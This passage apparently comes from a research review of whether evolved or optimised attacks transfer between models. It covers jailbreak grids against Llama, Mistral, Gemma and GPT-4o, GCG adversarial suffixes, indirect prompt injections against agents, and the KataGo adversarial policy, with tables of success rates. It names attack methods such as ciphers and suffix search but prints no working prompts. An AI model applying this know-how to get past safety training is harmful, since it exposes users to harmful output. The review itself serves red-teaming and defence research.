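Simione and Nolfi's own method, with its held-back opponents, did better. In five runs, predators from generation 130,000 did significantly better against prey from generation 70,000 than against prey from their own generation. Against opponents from the final generation, predators kept improving until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. Plain co-evolution produced no lasting progress in their experiments, so forgetting is a danger when selection depends only on results against current opponents. A fairly simple change to selection can prevent much of it.

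The choice of training opponents mattered too. The full method groups opponents according to which robots can beat them, takes the best from each group, and gives extra weight to results against strong opponents. A simplified version takes the ten strongest opponents regardless of group and omits the extra weighting. Both versions produced lasting progress, but predators from the full method scored higher against prey from the simplified version than against the prey they had evolved with. Prey from the full method likewise scored higher against the simplified version's predators than against their own. Severe overfitting would be expected to lower scores against unfamiliar opponents, but the simplified version's robots were weak enough to outweigh any such effect.

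### Players from separate training runs

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In 2017 Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure of it called joint-policy correlation in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They train two players together, repeat the training several times with only the random seed changed, and then pair each first player with each second player, including ones from other runs. The results form a square table. Pairs that trained together lie on the diagonal, and strangers lie off it. If D is the average score on the diagonal and O is the average off it, the proportional loss is

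R = (D − O) / D

In a simple game of laser tag on a small map, pairs that trained together had an average combined score of 30.4. Pairs that had not trained together averaged 20.0, about 34% lower. The drop was 72% on a larger map but less than 1% in a game where players gather apples, so its size depends heavily on the game.

The same formula works for a transfer matrix. Each player makes up the same share of the familiar pairs as of the unfamiliar ones, so differences in general strength cancel out. The invented matrix in the previous section has 60% and 25% on its diagonal and 15% and 40% off it, so D is 42.5%, O is 27.5%, and R is about 35%. For attacks, the table should contain only the attacker's score, because when one side's gain is the other's loss, the combined score is the same for every pair and R would always be zero.

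Lanctot and colleagues' remedy, policy-space response oracles, trains each new player against a mixture of all the earlier ones. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a strategy, and the "oracle" is whatever procedure finds a good response.) The method repeats four steps:

1. Play every stored player against every stored opponent and record the average scores in a table.
2. Work out from the table how often each side should use each of its stored players. One option is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures in which neither side can gain by changing its own.
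3. Train a new player against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new player to the store.

In rock-paper-scissors, this search takes only a few rounds. If both sides start with rock, the best response is paper. When only rock and paper are available, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the best response is then scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against that mixture, so the search ends. Training against only the latest player would have cycled through the three moves forever.

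Lanctot and colleagues tested a version designed for larger games. It reduced the loss in score when players were paired with strangers from 34% to about 6% on the small laser-tag map, and from 72% to 15% on the larger one. On the small map, pairs that trained together scored slightly lower, 28.2 instead of 30.4, but pairs that trained separately scored 26.6 instead of 20.0. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar later took a similar approach, using a league of opponents.

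### Core War

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is closer to computer security. Small programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other, and the last one running wins. Instructions and data occupy the same memory, so a program can overwrite its opponent's code. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and mutate such programs. MAP-Elites kept the best program for each combination of two traits: how many parallel processes it started and how much memory it used.

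In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate 1,000-step evolutionary search against each of 294 human-written programs. Programs that the language model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average. For 283 of the 294 human programs (96.3%), at least one evolved program won or tied, but each evolved program beat or tied an average of only 27.9% of them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the evolved programs are brittle and have probably overfitted their training opponents.

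That may well be true, but the gap between 96.3% and 27.9% is weak evidence for it. A large group will beat most opponents even if none of its members is a specialist. If eight programs each had an independent 27.9% chance of beating or tying any given opponent, at least one would succeed about 93% of the time, and this group had 294. The group's result also isn't a test on held-out opponents, because each of the 294 human programs had been the target of one of the searches. Showing overfitting would require comparing each evolved program's results against its own target with the other evolved programs' results against that same target. Some of what the programs learned probably did carry over to other opponents, since the unevolved programs won only 1.7% of the time, though that figure excludes ties and the 27.9% includes them.

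In the second experiment, each of 96 runs began with a different human program and lasted several rounds. In each round, the search evolved a new program against either the latest winner or up to ten past winners. Kumar and colleagues then tested the winners on 317 human programs. This is a much better test of generality, because the run itself produced every training opponent after the first.

On average, winners from later rounds could beat or tie a larger share of human programs. Kumar and colleagues single out one program that beat 80% of the human programs and beat or tied almost 85%. Training against a longer history also reduced cycling. The number of trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A was 77% lower with a history of ten rounds than with a history of one.

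Generality rose even when each program trained against only the latest winner. Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that a small but changing set of opponents can be enough to favour general programs. The rise may also have come from how each round's search began. It started with all the earlier winners in its grid, even when it no longer tested against them, so they remained available as parents and gave this version some protection against forgetting.

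Kumar and colleagues found that as the programs became more general, their scores against the test opponents also grew more similar across separate runs, but their source code did not. Different code was apparently arriving at similar behaviour. The effect was weak and showed up only in statistics across many runs, but it suggests that a collection of attacks could vary as text and still succeed and fail against the same defenders.

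To test whether variety within a search mattered, Kumar and colleagues replaced the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell, so that all candidates competed for one place. The search then found weaker programs in every round, and the difference was larger in later rounds. Keeping different kinds of program therefore helped the search beat its training opponents. The experiment did not test whether variety also made the winners more general, because it compared training fitness and not success against the human programs.

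### From games to attacks on models

An attacker can avoid forgetting by keeping every old prompt and trying them one after another, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player can make only one move per round. Only one prompt has to work, so for an attacker with many attempts, whether any prompt succeeds matters more than the average success rate. A large set of brittle, specialised prompts may therefore be dangerous. The average would matter more if attempts were limited or if the defender blocked users after repeated failures.

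A trained attacker is more like a player in a game, because it has one set of weights, and learning to write a new kind of prompt can make it worse at writing the old kind. A defender that keeps learning can forget in the same way. If training against new attacks weakens its resistance to old ones, the old attacks become useful again, as in the cycle of predators and prey. The defender would have its own hall of fame if it kept training on stored attacks.

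The conditions for overspecialisation and disengagement also exist outside games. A chatbot has to resist many styles of attack across many harmful topics, and an attacker can improve at one combination of style and topic while neglecting the rest. Disengagement occurs when all of an attacker's attempts at a goal fail, or all succeed.

However, the size of the losses in games is a poor guide to how much less effective attacks would be against other defenders. Players in separate laser-tag runs could develop different habits by chance, and each pair learned to deal only with its own habits. Chatbots are less independent of one another than those players were, so they may share more weaknesses, which would help attacks evolved on one chatbot work on others.

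## Attacks evolved against a fixed model

The simplest way to learn how many weaknesses models share is to evolve attacks against one fixed model and replay them on others. Because the defender doesn't change, an attack that works early in the search still works at the end, so there is little pressure to discard it.

### Fooled image networks and PDF malware

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used evolutionary algorithms, including MAP-Elites, to produce images that people can't recognise but a neural network classifier labels with great confidence. They showed images evolved against one network to a second network trained on the same data. Both networks labelled some of the images with at least 99.99% confidence, but other images fooled only the network they had evolved against.

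Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, evolved malicious PDF files to evade two malware detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. For each of 500 starting files, the search found a variant that evaded PDFrate and one that evaded Hidost, with the malicious behavior intact. Of the 500 variants evolved against Hidost, 387 (77%) also evaded PDFrate, but fewer than 1% of those evolved against PDFrate evaded Hidost. Because the search always succeeded against both detectors, a difference in how hard they are to evade can't explain this gap. Averaging the two transfer rates would hide it.

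*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reported that short strings of words that mislead one language model also mislead others, but all the models it attacked for a given task were trained on the same dataset.

### Rainbow Teaming's transfer table

Samvelyan and colleagues evolved three grids of 100 jailbreak prompts against each of four open chatbots, then sent every prompt to the other three chatbots and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each prompt got four replies and counted as a success if Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, flagged any of them.

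| Prompts made for | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, the prompts were about half as successful on another chatbot as on their own. Success rates for individual pairs ranged from 1% to 93%, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular pair. Samvelyan and colleagues note that prompts transfer better from safer models to less safe ones. Prompts made for the two Llama models succeeded 64–82% of the time on Mistral and Vicuna, while prompts made for Mistral and Vicuna succeeded only 1–16% of the time on the Llamas.

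Each of the four open chatbots was most vulnerable to the prompts evolved against it, although Vicuna's prompts did almost as well on Mistral as Mistral's own (93% against 96%). The search reached at least 90% success against all four, so none was much harder to attack than the others by the measure used earlier. Nearly all the success lost when prompts were transferred to another chatbot therefore counts as specificity. The joint-policy correlation formula gives a proportional loss of 49%.

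Some of that loss may come from weak attacks rather than quirks, because a search against an easy defender can succeed without finding strong attacks. Once a prompt gets a thoroughly harmful answer from Mistral, nothing in the search favours prompts that would also get past Llama 2. But weakness doesn't explain the losses in the other direction. The prompts made for Llama 2 had beaten a strong defender, yet they succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral, compared with 96% for Mistral's own prompts. The table also has no results for unevolved prompts, so part of the success on Mistral and Vicuna may come from requests they would have answered anyway.

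How often attacks succeed against the defender they evolved with depends heavily on how well the search works. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) reran Rainbow Teaming with a small model writing the mutations and 1,000 iterations instead of 2,000. Starting from one set of harmful questions, the rerun's attacks succeeded 2.84% of the time on Gemma 2, while the paper's own version of the algorithm reached 89.04% from the same questions. If attacks evolved against another chatbot had succeeded 30% of the time on Gemma 2, they would have looked far better than the rerun's attacks but far worse than those from RainbowPlus.

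### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra tested attacks on four successive generations of Google's Gemma, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters. This is close to what a developer does when running old attacks on a new release. MAP-Elites sorted the attacks by strategy, encoding (such as a simple cipher or none) and category of harm, and each run tried about 10,000 candidates. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged whether each reply was a refusal, whether it was harmful and whether it was relevant. A harmful and relevant reply scored 1, a relevant but harmless one 0.3, and a refusal 0.

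An attack counted as successful if the defender did not refuse and the judge called the reply harmful. Mitra did three runs per generation with different random seeds and replayed each finished grid on the other three generations. Attacks succeeded 12.3–33.7% of the time on the generation they had evolved against and 1.4–7.9% of the time on the others. These are the results for three of the generations:

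| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to its own attacks | 21.3% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Harmful replies to other generations' attacks | 4.7–7.9% | 4.5–6.7% | 1.4–2.8% |
| Harmful replies to unevolved requests | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Non-refusals of its own attacks | 59.4% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Non-refusals of other generations' attacks | 49–52% | 44–46% | 14–18% |

Attacks evolved against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on that model and 2.4% of the time when replayed on Gemma 4, a loss of 31.3 percentage points. This loss can be split using the earlier arithmetic and Mitra's figures, though the paper doesn't report the split itself. Attacks evolved against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time, so 21.4 points of the loss come from Gemma 4 being harder to attack and the other 9.9 from the attacks being specific to Gemma 3. Unevolved requests succeeded 4.6% of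 the time on Gemma 4. Evolving attacks against Gemma 4 raised that rate by 7.7 points, but the attacks from Gemma 3 did 2.2 points worse than the unevolved requests, so none of the benefit of evolution transferred.

That doesn't mean evolution made the attacks worse. The unevolved requests were 400 plain questions from a standard benchmark, whereas the grid keeps an attack for every combination of strategy, encoding and harm that the search fills, even those that rarely work. About two-thirds of the attacks made for Gemma 3 failed on Gemma 3 itself. A fairer baseline would put random requests into the same mix of strategies and encodings without selecting among them. Mitra also ran the baseline only once per model.

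The transfer rate is low even counting only the attacks that worked on Gemma 3. Even if every success on Gemma 4 came from one of these attacks, only about one in 14 of them would have transferred.

Comparing categories of harm helps show whether old attacks failed because Gemma 4 was harder to attack or because they were specific to Gemma 3. On Gemma 3, 83.3% of the cybercrime attacks succeeded, but even freshly evolved ones succeeded only 1.9% of the time on Gemma 4. Google seems to have largely closed that weakness, so the old cybercrime attacks' failure is weak evidence of whether they had overfitted Gemma 3. Gemma 4 was still vulnerable to misinformation attacks, and fresh ones succeeded 52.8% of the time. Misinformation fills roughly a seventh of the grid, so even if it accounted for every success that carried over from Gemma 3, at most about 17% of the old misinformation attacks worked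 on Gemma 4. Most of them therefore failed even though Gemma 4 was vulnerable to other misinformation attacks.

With three seeds per model, even complete separation between two generations can't give a p-value below 0.10, so Mitra makes no claims of statistical significance. Runs also differed a lot. In one of the three runs against Gemma 4, 69.4% of the copyright attacks succeeded, compared with 2.8% in each of the other two. A single search can evidently miss a weakness that another finds, so any estimate of a defender's hardness is uncertain.

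The judge adds further uncertainty. Mitra had a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model re-score 52 replies to the highest-scoring attacks. It agreed with 34 of the smaller judge's 46 harmful verdicts, or 74%. Overall agreement on harm was weak, with a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. False alarms would make true transfer even lower than reported, while missed harmful replies would make it higher. The audit provides little evidence of how common such misses are, since it included only six replies that the smaller judge had not called harmful.

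### Replies that are neither refusals nor harmful

The first version of Mitra's paper counted every non-refusal as a success. The second version, from November 2026, also requires the reply to be harmful, and it reports both rates. Counting all non-refusals overstated success by a factor of 2–3 on the home generation and 6–16 on the other generations.

A reply that isn't a refusal can still give the attacker nothing useful. The defender might misread an encoded request, for example, or discuss the topic in general terms. In Mitra's replays, most replies that weren't refusals were harmless.

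The error is larger in replays, probably because the search rewards harmful replies more than harmless ones. On the home model, evolution favours attacks that both avoid a refusal and draw out harmful content. On another model, the same attack may still avoid a refusal but draw out only a harmless reply.

How well the attacks transfer depends on how success is measured. On Gemma 4, attacks from other generations avoided refusal 41–53% as often as Gemma 4's own attacks did, which would fit Rainbow Teaming's average of about half, but they drew harmful replies only 11–23% as often. On Gemma 3, the figures were 64–67% and 13–20%. Avoiding a refusal seems to depend much less on the particular model than getting a harmful answer does.

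### Shared methods, different prompts

Searches against different models may also find the same method independently. In an earlier paper, *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), Mitra found that one simple cipher appeared in the best attack on three of four models. Attacks that relied on a persona or a claim of authority were more specific to each model. Mitra describes these as observations, not a controlled transfer test. They suggest that a kind of attack can work across models even when the individual prompts don't, and the replays between Gemma generations are consistent with that.

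*JailbreakSkill* (2026) evolves reusable procedures, called skills, for rewriting harmful requests. The skills write a new prompt for each request, so testing them on another model is closer to rerunning a frozen attacker than to replaying stored text. The paper applied seven skills unchanged to two models they had not evolved against. Transfer still varied by skill and model. Two skills became more successful on both models, while another two did much worse on one of them, GLM 5.2.

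### The dispute over optimised suffixes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a related search method that produced the best-known transfer results. GCG searches for a short, usually meaningless string to add to the end of a harmful request. At each step it uses gradients to pick promising changes to the string, tests a sample of them and keeps the best. This is much like evolution with guided mutations and one survivor per generation, except that the attacker needs the defender's weights.

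Zou and colleagues optimised each suffix on many requests and several small open models at once. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, none of which the search had used. The success rate on Claude was only 2.1%. Because the search used several models, these results don't show how well an attack optimised against a single defender transfers.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They optimised three suffixes on each of the source-model combinations that had worked best for Zou and colleagues. They measured how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful replies above the rate without it, so requests that the defender would have answered anyway did not count as successes. Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on MPT and Guanaco, but the average gain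 was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling, all of which were trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes made for Llama 2 7B also failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

Those failures are weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem. On Llama 2 13B, suffixes optimised directly on the model raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only four points. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and some searches never found a suffix that worked even on the model used to optimise it.

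The two papers also differ less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little on GPT-4. They say that suffixes which transfer to the resistant models may well exist, but that GCG doesn't find them reliably. They also judged responses with a safety classifier, where Zou and colleagues had matched text strings, and they chose more varied requests because 25 of the originals mention bombs.

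Later papers have argued that suffixes do transfer between models. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* argues that even a suffix optimised on one model and a single request is inherently transferable. *SlotGCG* (2026), which also chooses where in the prompt to place its text, optimised on one small Vicuna model and reports transfer comparable to or better than that of the original method. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call transfer well established. They made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and found that those made for Llama 3.2 worked better on the less resistant Qwen 2.5 than those made for Qwen worked on Llama, the same asymmetry as in Rainbow Teaming. It is much easier to find some that transfer among 10,000 suffixes than among three, so their results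 are compatible with those of Meade and colleagues.

Tests on agents can avoid unreliable judges by having a program check the agent's action. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to write indirect prompt injections for agents running on Qwen3-4B. They selected tasks and runs in which the injection had worked at least once on that model, and replayed those injections on seven other models. One set of injections came from searches on a single task, and the other from searches on many tasks at once.

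| Tested on | Made for one task | Made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (home) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Injections evolved for many tasks succeeded less often than single-task injections against the model they evolved against, but more often against the other Qwen models. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about three-quarters of their original success rate, compared with two-fifths for single-task injections. Selecting for success on several tasks may also have made the injections less dependent on the original model.

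Much of the drop on GPT-5 is probably because GPT-5 is harder to attack. Hofer and colleagues also ran a search that used a language model to write injections and tested them directly on GPT-5, and it succeeded only about 4.5% of the time. This figure gives only a rough idea of how much of the drop is due to GPT-5 being harder to attack, because it covers more tasks and comes from a different method, as GCG can't run without GPT-5's weights. They also found that GCG worked about as well on Qwen3-4B with random changes as with gradients, which makes it closely comparable to evolution.

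The newest measurement is by Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues in *AnchorRep*, a September 2026 paper about a defence against transferred attacks. They made 100 suffixes on each of 20 open models and, as a baseline, tested them on five models without the defence. Mistral gave harmful replies to 77% of its own suffixes and, on average, to 34% of those from 18 of the others. On Llama 3 the rates were 5% for its own suffixes and 1–2% for the others. On Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 and Phi-3, a model's own suffixes had no clear advantage, but hardly any suffixes worked on those models, so the comparison is weak evidence.

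Suffixes made for Llama 3 show how comparing along a row can mislead. They succeeded 31% of the time on Mistral and only 5% on Llama 3, but suffixes made for Mistral succeeded on Mistral more than twice as often as those made for Llama 3.

### Why the results differ

Different rules for success explain part of the disagreement. Mitra required a harmful reply and took one reply per attack, while Samvelyan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of four attempts worked. Repeated attempts raise low success rates proportionally more than high ones. Suppose an attack works 70% of the time on the chatbot it evolved against and 20% of the time on another. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in four is 99% on the first and 59% on the second. Allowing four attempts therefore raises the second chatbot's rate from 29% of the first's to 60%, with no change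 to the attack or either chatbot. Hostile users can retry, so best-of-four results may describe the danger to a deployed chatbot more accurately, but they make it harder to see how specific an attack is to the chatbot it evolved against.

Transfer also depends on how closely related the models are, but a shared brand name is a poor measure of that. Hofer and colleagues found much better transfer within the Qwen3 family than outside it, whereas attacks on one Gemma generation rarely drew harmful replies from the next. The Qwen3 models belong to one generation and differ mainly in size and in how much they reason before answering. The Gemma models come from four releases over about two years, and Google added image input between the second and third. Mistral and Vicuna come from different developers, yet 93% of the prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues evolved against Vicuna also worked on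 Mistral.

The premise that a successful attack depends mostly on the defender's peculiarities therefore fits some pairs of models much better than others. It fits the Gemma generations well, at least when an attack counts as successful only if the reply is harmful. But many prompts evolved against a strong defender also work on a weak one, so the premise fits those pairs poorly.

Search budget and software also affect an attack's success rate on the model it was made for, which is the baseline for measuring transfer. In Wertheizer and colleagues' transfer test, 5% of the suffixes made for Vicuna worked on Vicuna. In another experiment with a different implementation of GCG, the rate must have been at least 32%, because their defence lowered it by 32 percentage points. Zou and colleagues, using a more lenient judge, reported success on 99 of 100 requests against a Vicuna model.

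There is some evidence that optimising a suffix for longer makes it neither more nor less general across requests. Wertheizer and colleagues took suffixes made for one request to Mistral and added them to unrelated requests, where they worked 51.3% of the time. Poorly optimised suffixes did about as well as thoroughly optimised ones. To test the same thing across models, a researcher could save attacks at several points in one search and replay each batch on other defenders. If later batches did better against the original defender and worse against the others, the search would be overfitting to the original defender.

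## Why some attacks work on models they never met

Developers train models on overlapping data with similar methods, so models may share many of their weaknesses. A search that closely fits one model could therefore produce attacks that work on many others. This would weaken the argument for overfitting, which depends mainly on the premise that the weaknesses an attack exploits are mostly specific to one defender.

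### Fragile patterns in the data

The clearest evidence of shared weaknesses comes from image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number that a classifier can compute from an image. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the correct label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) over images x is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Some features help to classify ordinary images but are not robust, because a change too small for people to notice can reverse what they indicate. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these features.

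To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered photos from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. They changed each photo slightly so that a network put it in a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, most of the photos would look mislabelled, but a new network trained on them classified 63.3% of ordinary test photos correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, every photo of one class got the same wrong label. For example, all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned only what a person can see would then classify ordinary dogs as cats, but the new network still scored 43.7%. It must have learned from the slight changes, so these contained patterns that also predict the class in unaltered photos.

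Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on photos altered in the second way to fool one network, a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these photos. We would expect this if attacks transfer because networks learn the same fragile features.

Some attacks don't use such features. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that networks can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these attacks adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. The premise about peculiarities holds for bugs but not for attacks that use shared features. The fooling images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved may have included both kinds, since only some of them worked on a second network.

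### Similar internal representations

A language model turns each prompt into lists of numbers, called representations, before it writes a reply. Ball and colleagues mention earlier studies in which jailbreaks made the representations of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones. If two models represent prompts in similar ways, a rewording that disguises a harmful request in one may also disguise it in the other.

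In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A prompt's strength on a model was the average harmfulness score of the ten replies. To compare two models' representations, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model. Similarity was the number of neighbour links the two models shared, divided by the number found in either. If the models agreed on 50 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33.

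The more similar two models' representations were, the better a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Strength was a good predictor for every pair with very similar representations, but also for some dissimilar pairs.

Angell and colleagues also made models more alike and measured the effect. They trained one model, the student, to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and included some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards. In one of three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models agreed on about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more successful on the model it had imitated. This is better evidence than a correlation, but imitation may also have changed the student in other ways. Similarity rose early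 in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer of the network.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared altering images with directly altering a classifier's internal numbers. The altered images often fooled other classifiers, but the internal alterations hardly transferred. Two networks may group the same inputs together but store them in different arrangements, so an internal change made for one need not work on the other. Evolved attacks work through the input, so a similar grouping may be enough for them to transfer.

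### Shared training

Some weaknesses may come from how all language models work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, found the highest average transfer rate, about 43%, for an attack that exploits models' tendency to continue a text the way it began. Models learn that tendency from predicting text, whatever safety training they later receive.

Shared training data seems to matter less than one might expect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models with a billion parameters each. The models came from 25 datasets for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Each dataset had three pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed, which gave 75 models. Chang and colleagues gave each of these the same safety training twice, again with different seeds, to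 produce the 150. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Prompts reliable on one that are reliable on the other | Same best attack template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | not given |

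A prompt counts as reliable if it avoids refusal at least nine times in ten. The results partly support the premise about peculiarities, since a search for the single best template would usually find a different one after a new pretraining run, even on identical data. Reusing the same seed did little to prevent this, because small differences in computation were enough to change the course of training.

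However, an attack can still work well on a new model even if it is no longer the best attack. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. Models from another training run on the same data answered these prompts about 93% as often as the original model did, and models trained on different data answered them about 92% as often. Most of the successful prompts therefore exploited something that all these models had in common.

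That figure may overstate how well evolved attacks would transfer. The prompts came from public collections, so nobody had fitted them to any one of these models. Chang and colleagues also counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. In Mitra's experiments, such replies transferred much more readily than harmful ones. Chang and colleagues' judge also missed many refusals, and a check of its labels lowered the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The models shared a design and the same safety data, which may be part of why results agreed so closely even between models with different pretraining data.

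The comparison suggests that if a developer retrains an existing base model, most old attacks will probably keep working. *One Leak Away* (2025) supports this. It used the representations of a Llama 2 chat model to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had not seen, and was right at least about 75% of the time. A newly pretrained model is more likely to be vulnerable to different prompts. The four Gemma generations that Mitra tested differ in size, so they presumably come from separate pretraining runs, which may help explain why attacks transferred so poorly between them.

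### Why a tougher defender can produce more general attacks

Rainbow Teaming's prompts transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than in the other direction, perhaps because a search against a weak defender can succeed with weak attacks. Training a defender to resist attacks stops the easy ones from working. The attacks that still work are more likely to exploit a weakness that ordinary training doesn't remove, and less protected models will often have that weakness too.

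Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They attacked several versions of a ResNet-50, some of them trained to resist small alterations, by altering 1,000 images for each version so that it would assign each image a particular wrong class. They then tested the altered images on other networks and counted a success only if the other network chose that same wrong class.

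| Tested on | Ordinary source | Slightly robust source | More robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Each row compares attacks on the same network, so differences in how hard the networks are to fool can't explain the gains. VGG16 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, like the source, while ViT and CLIP are transformers. A slightly robust source improved transfer to all four. Making the source more robust improved transfer to the transformers further but reduced transfer to the convolutional networks. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source doesn't rely on the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so attacks on it don't alter those features. Attacks from more robust sources worked better against networks that had themselves been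 adversarially trained.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues later complicated this explanation in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023). They saw the same rise and fall and traced it to two opposing effects. Adversarial training makes a network smoother (its gradient changes less as the image changes), which helps attacks transfer. But it also makes the network's gradients less similar to those of ordinary networks, which hinders transfer. In their lower bound on the probability of transfer, the penalty for mismatched gradients is proportional to √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest similarity between the two networks' gradients on any image. Even a small mismatch can weaken this guarantee a good deal. The square root is 0 when the gradients always point the same way, but it is already 0.2 at a similarity of 0.98 and reaches 1 at a similarity of 0.5.

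Zhang and colleagues also produced better sources by making networks smoother without adversarial training. A source's resistance to attack may therefore matter less than the smoothness that comes with it.

Robust defenders are also probably not all alike. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found that more robust networks had more similar representations when trained on the large ImageNet collection, but not consistently when trained on two smaller datasets. The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. An attack that beats one robust network may still fail on another.

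### The Go attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against frozen versions of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. They started with early versions and moved on to the latest. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This attacker won 99.9% of games against the latest version with look-ahead switched off.

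This first attacker overfitted. As training continued, its win rate against an earlier version of KataGo fell to about 22%, although that version was the weaker player. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against each version, and each attacker did better against the version it had trained on than against the other. One version being easier to beat can't explain both results.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, which lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays high until just before the capture. The attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs, and a public Go server ranked it as a novice.

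The second attacker's trick can work against Go programs other than KataGo when a person plays it, though the attacker itself rarely beats them. When Wang and colleagues ran the attacker unchanged against two other superhuman programs, it won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Those results, taken alone, suggest that it badly overfitted to KataGo. But one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from records of the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that the team had not built and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

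Many programs shared the weakness, but the trained attacker's way of exploiting it fitted only KataGo. The attacker plans its moves by predicting the opponent's replies with KataGo's own network. Those predictions are often wrong against Leela Zero, and the attacker can't adjust as a person can.

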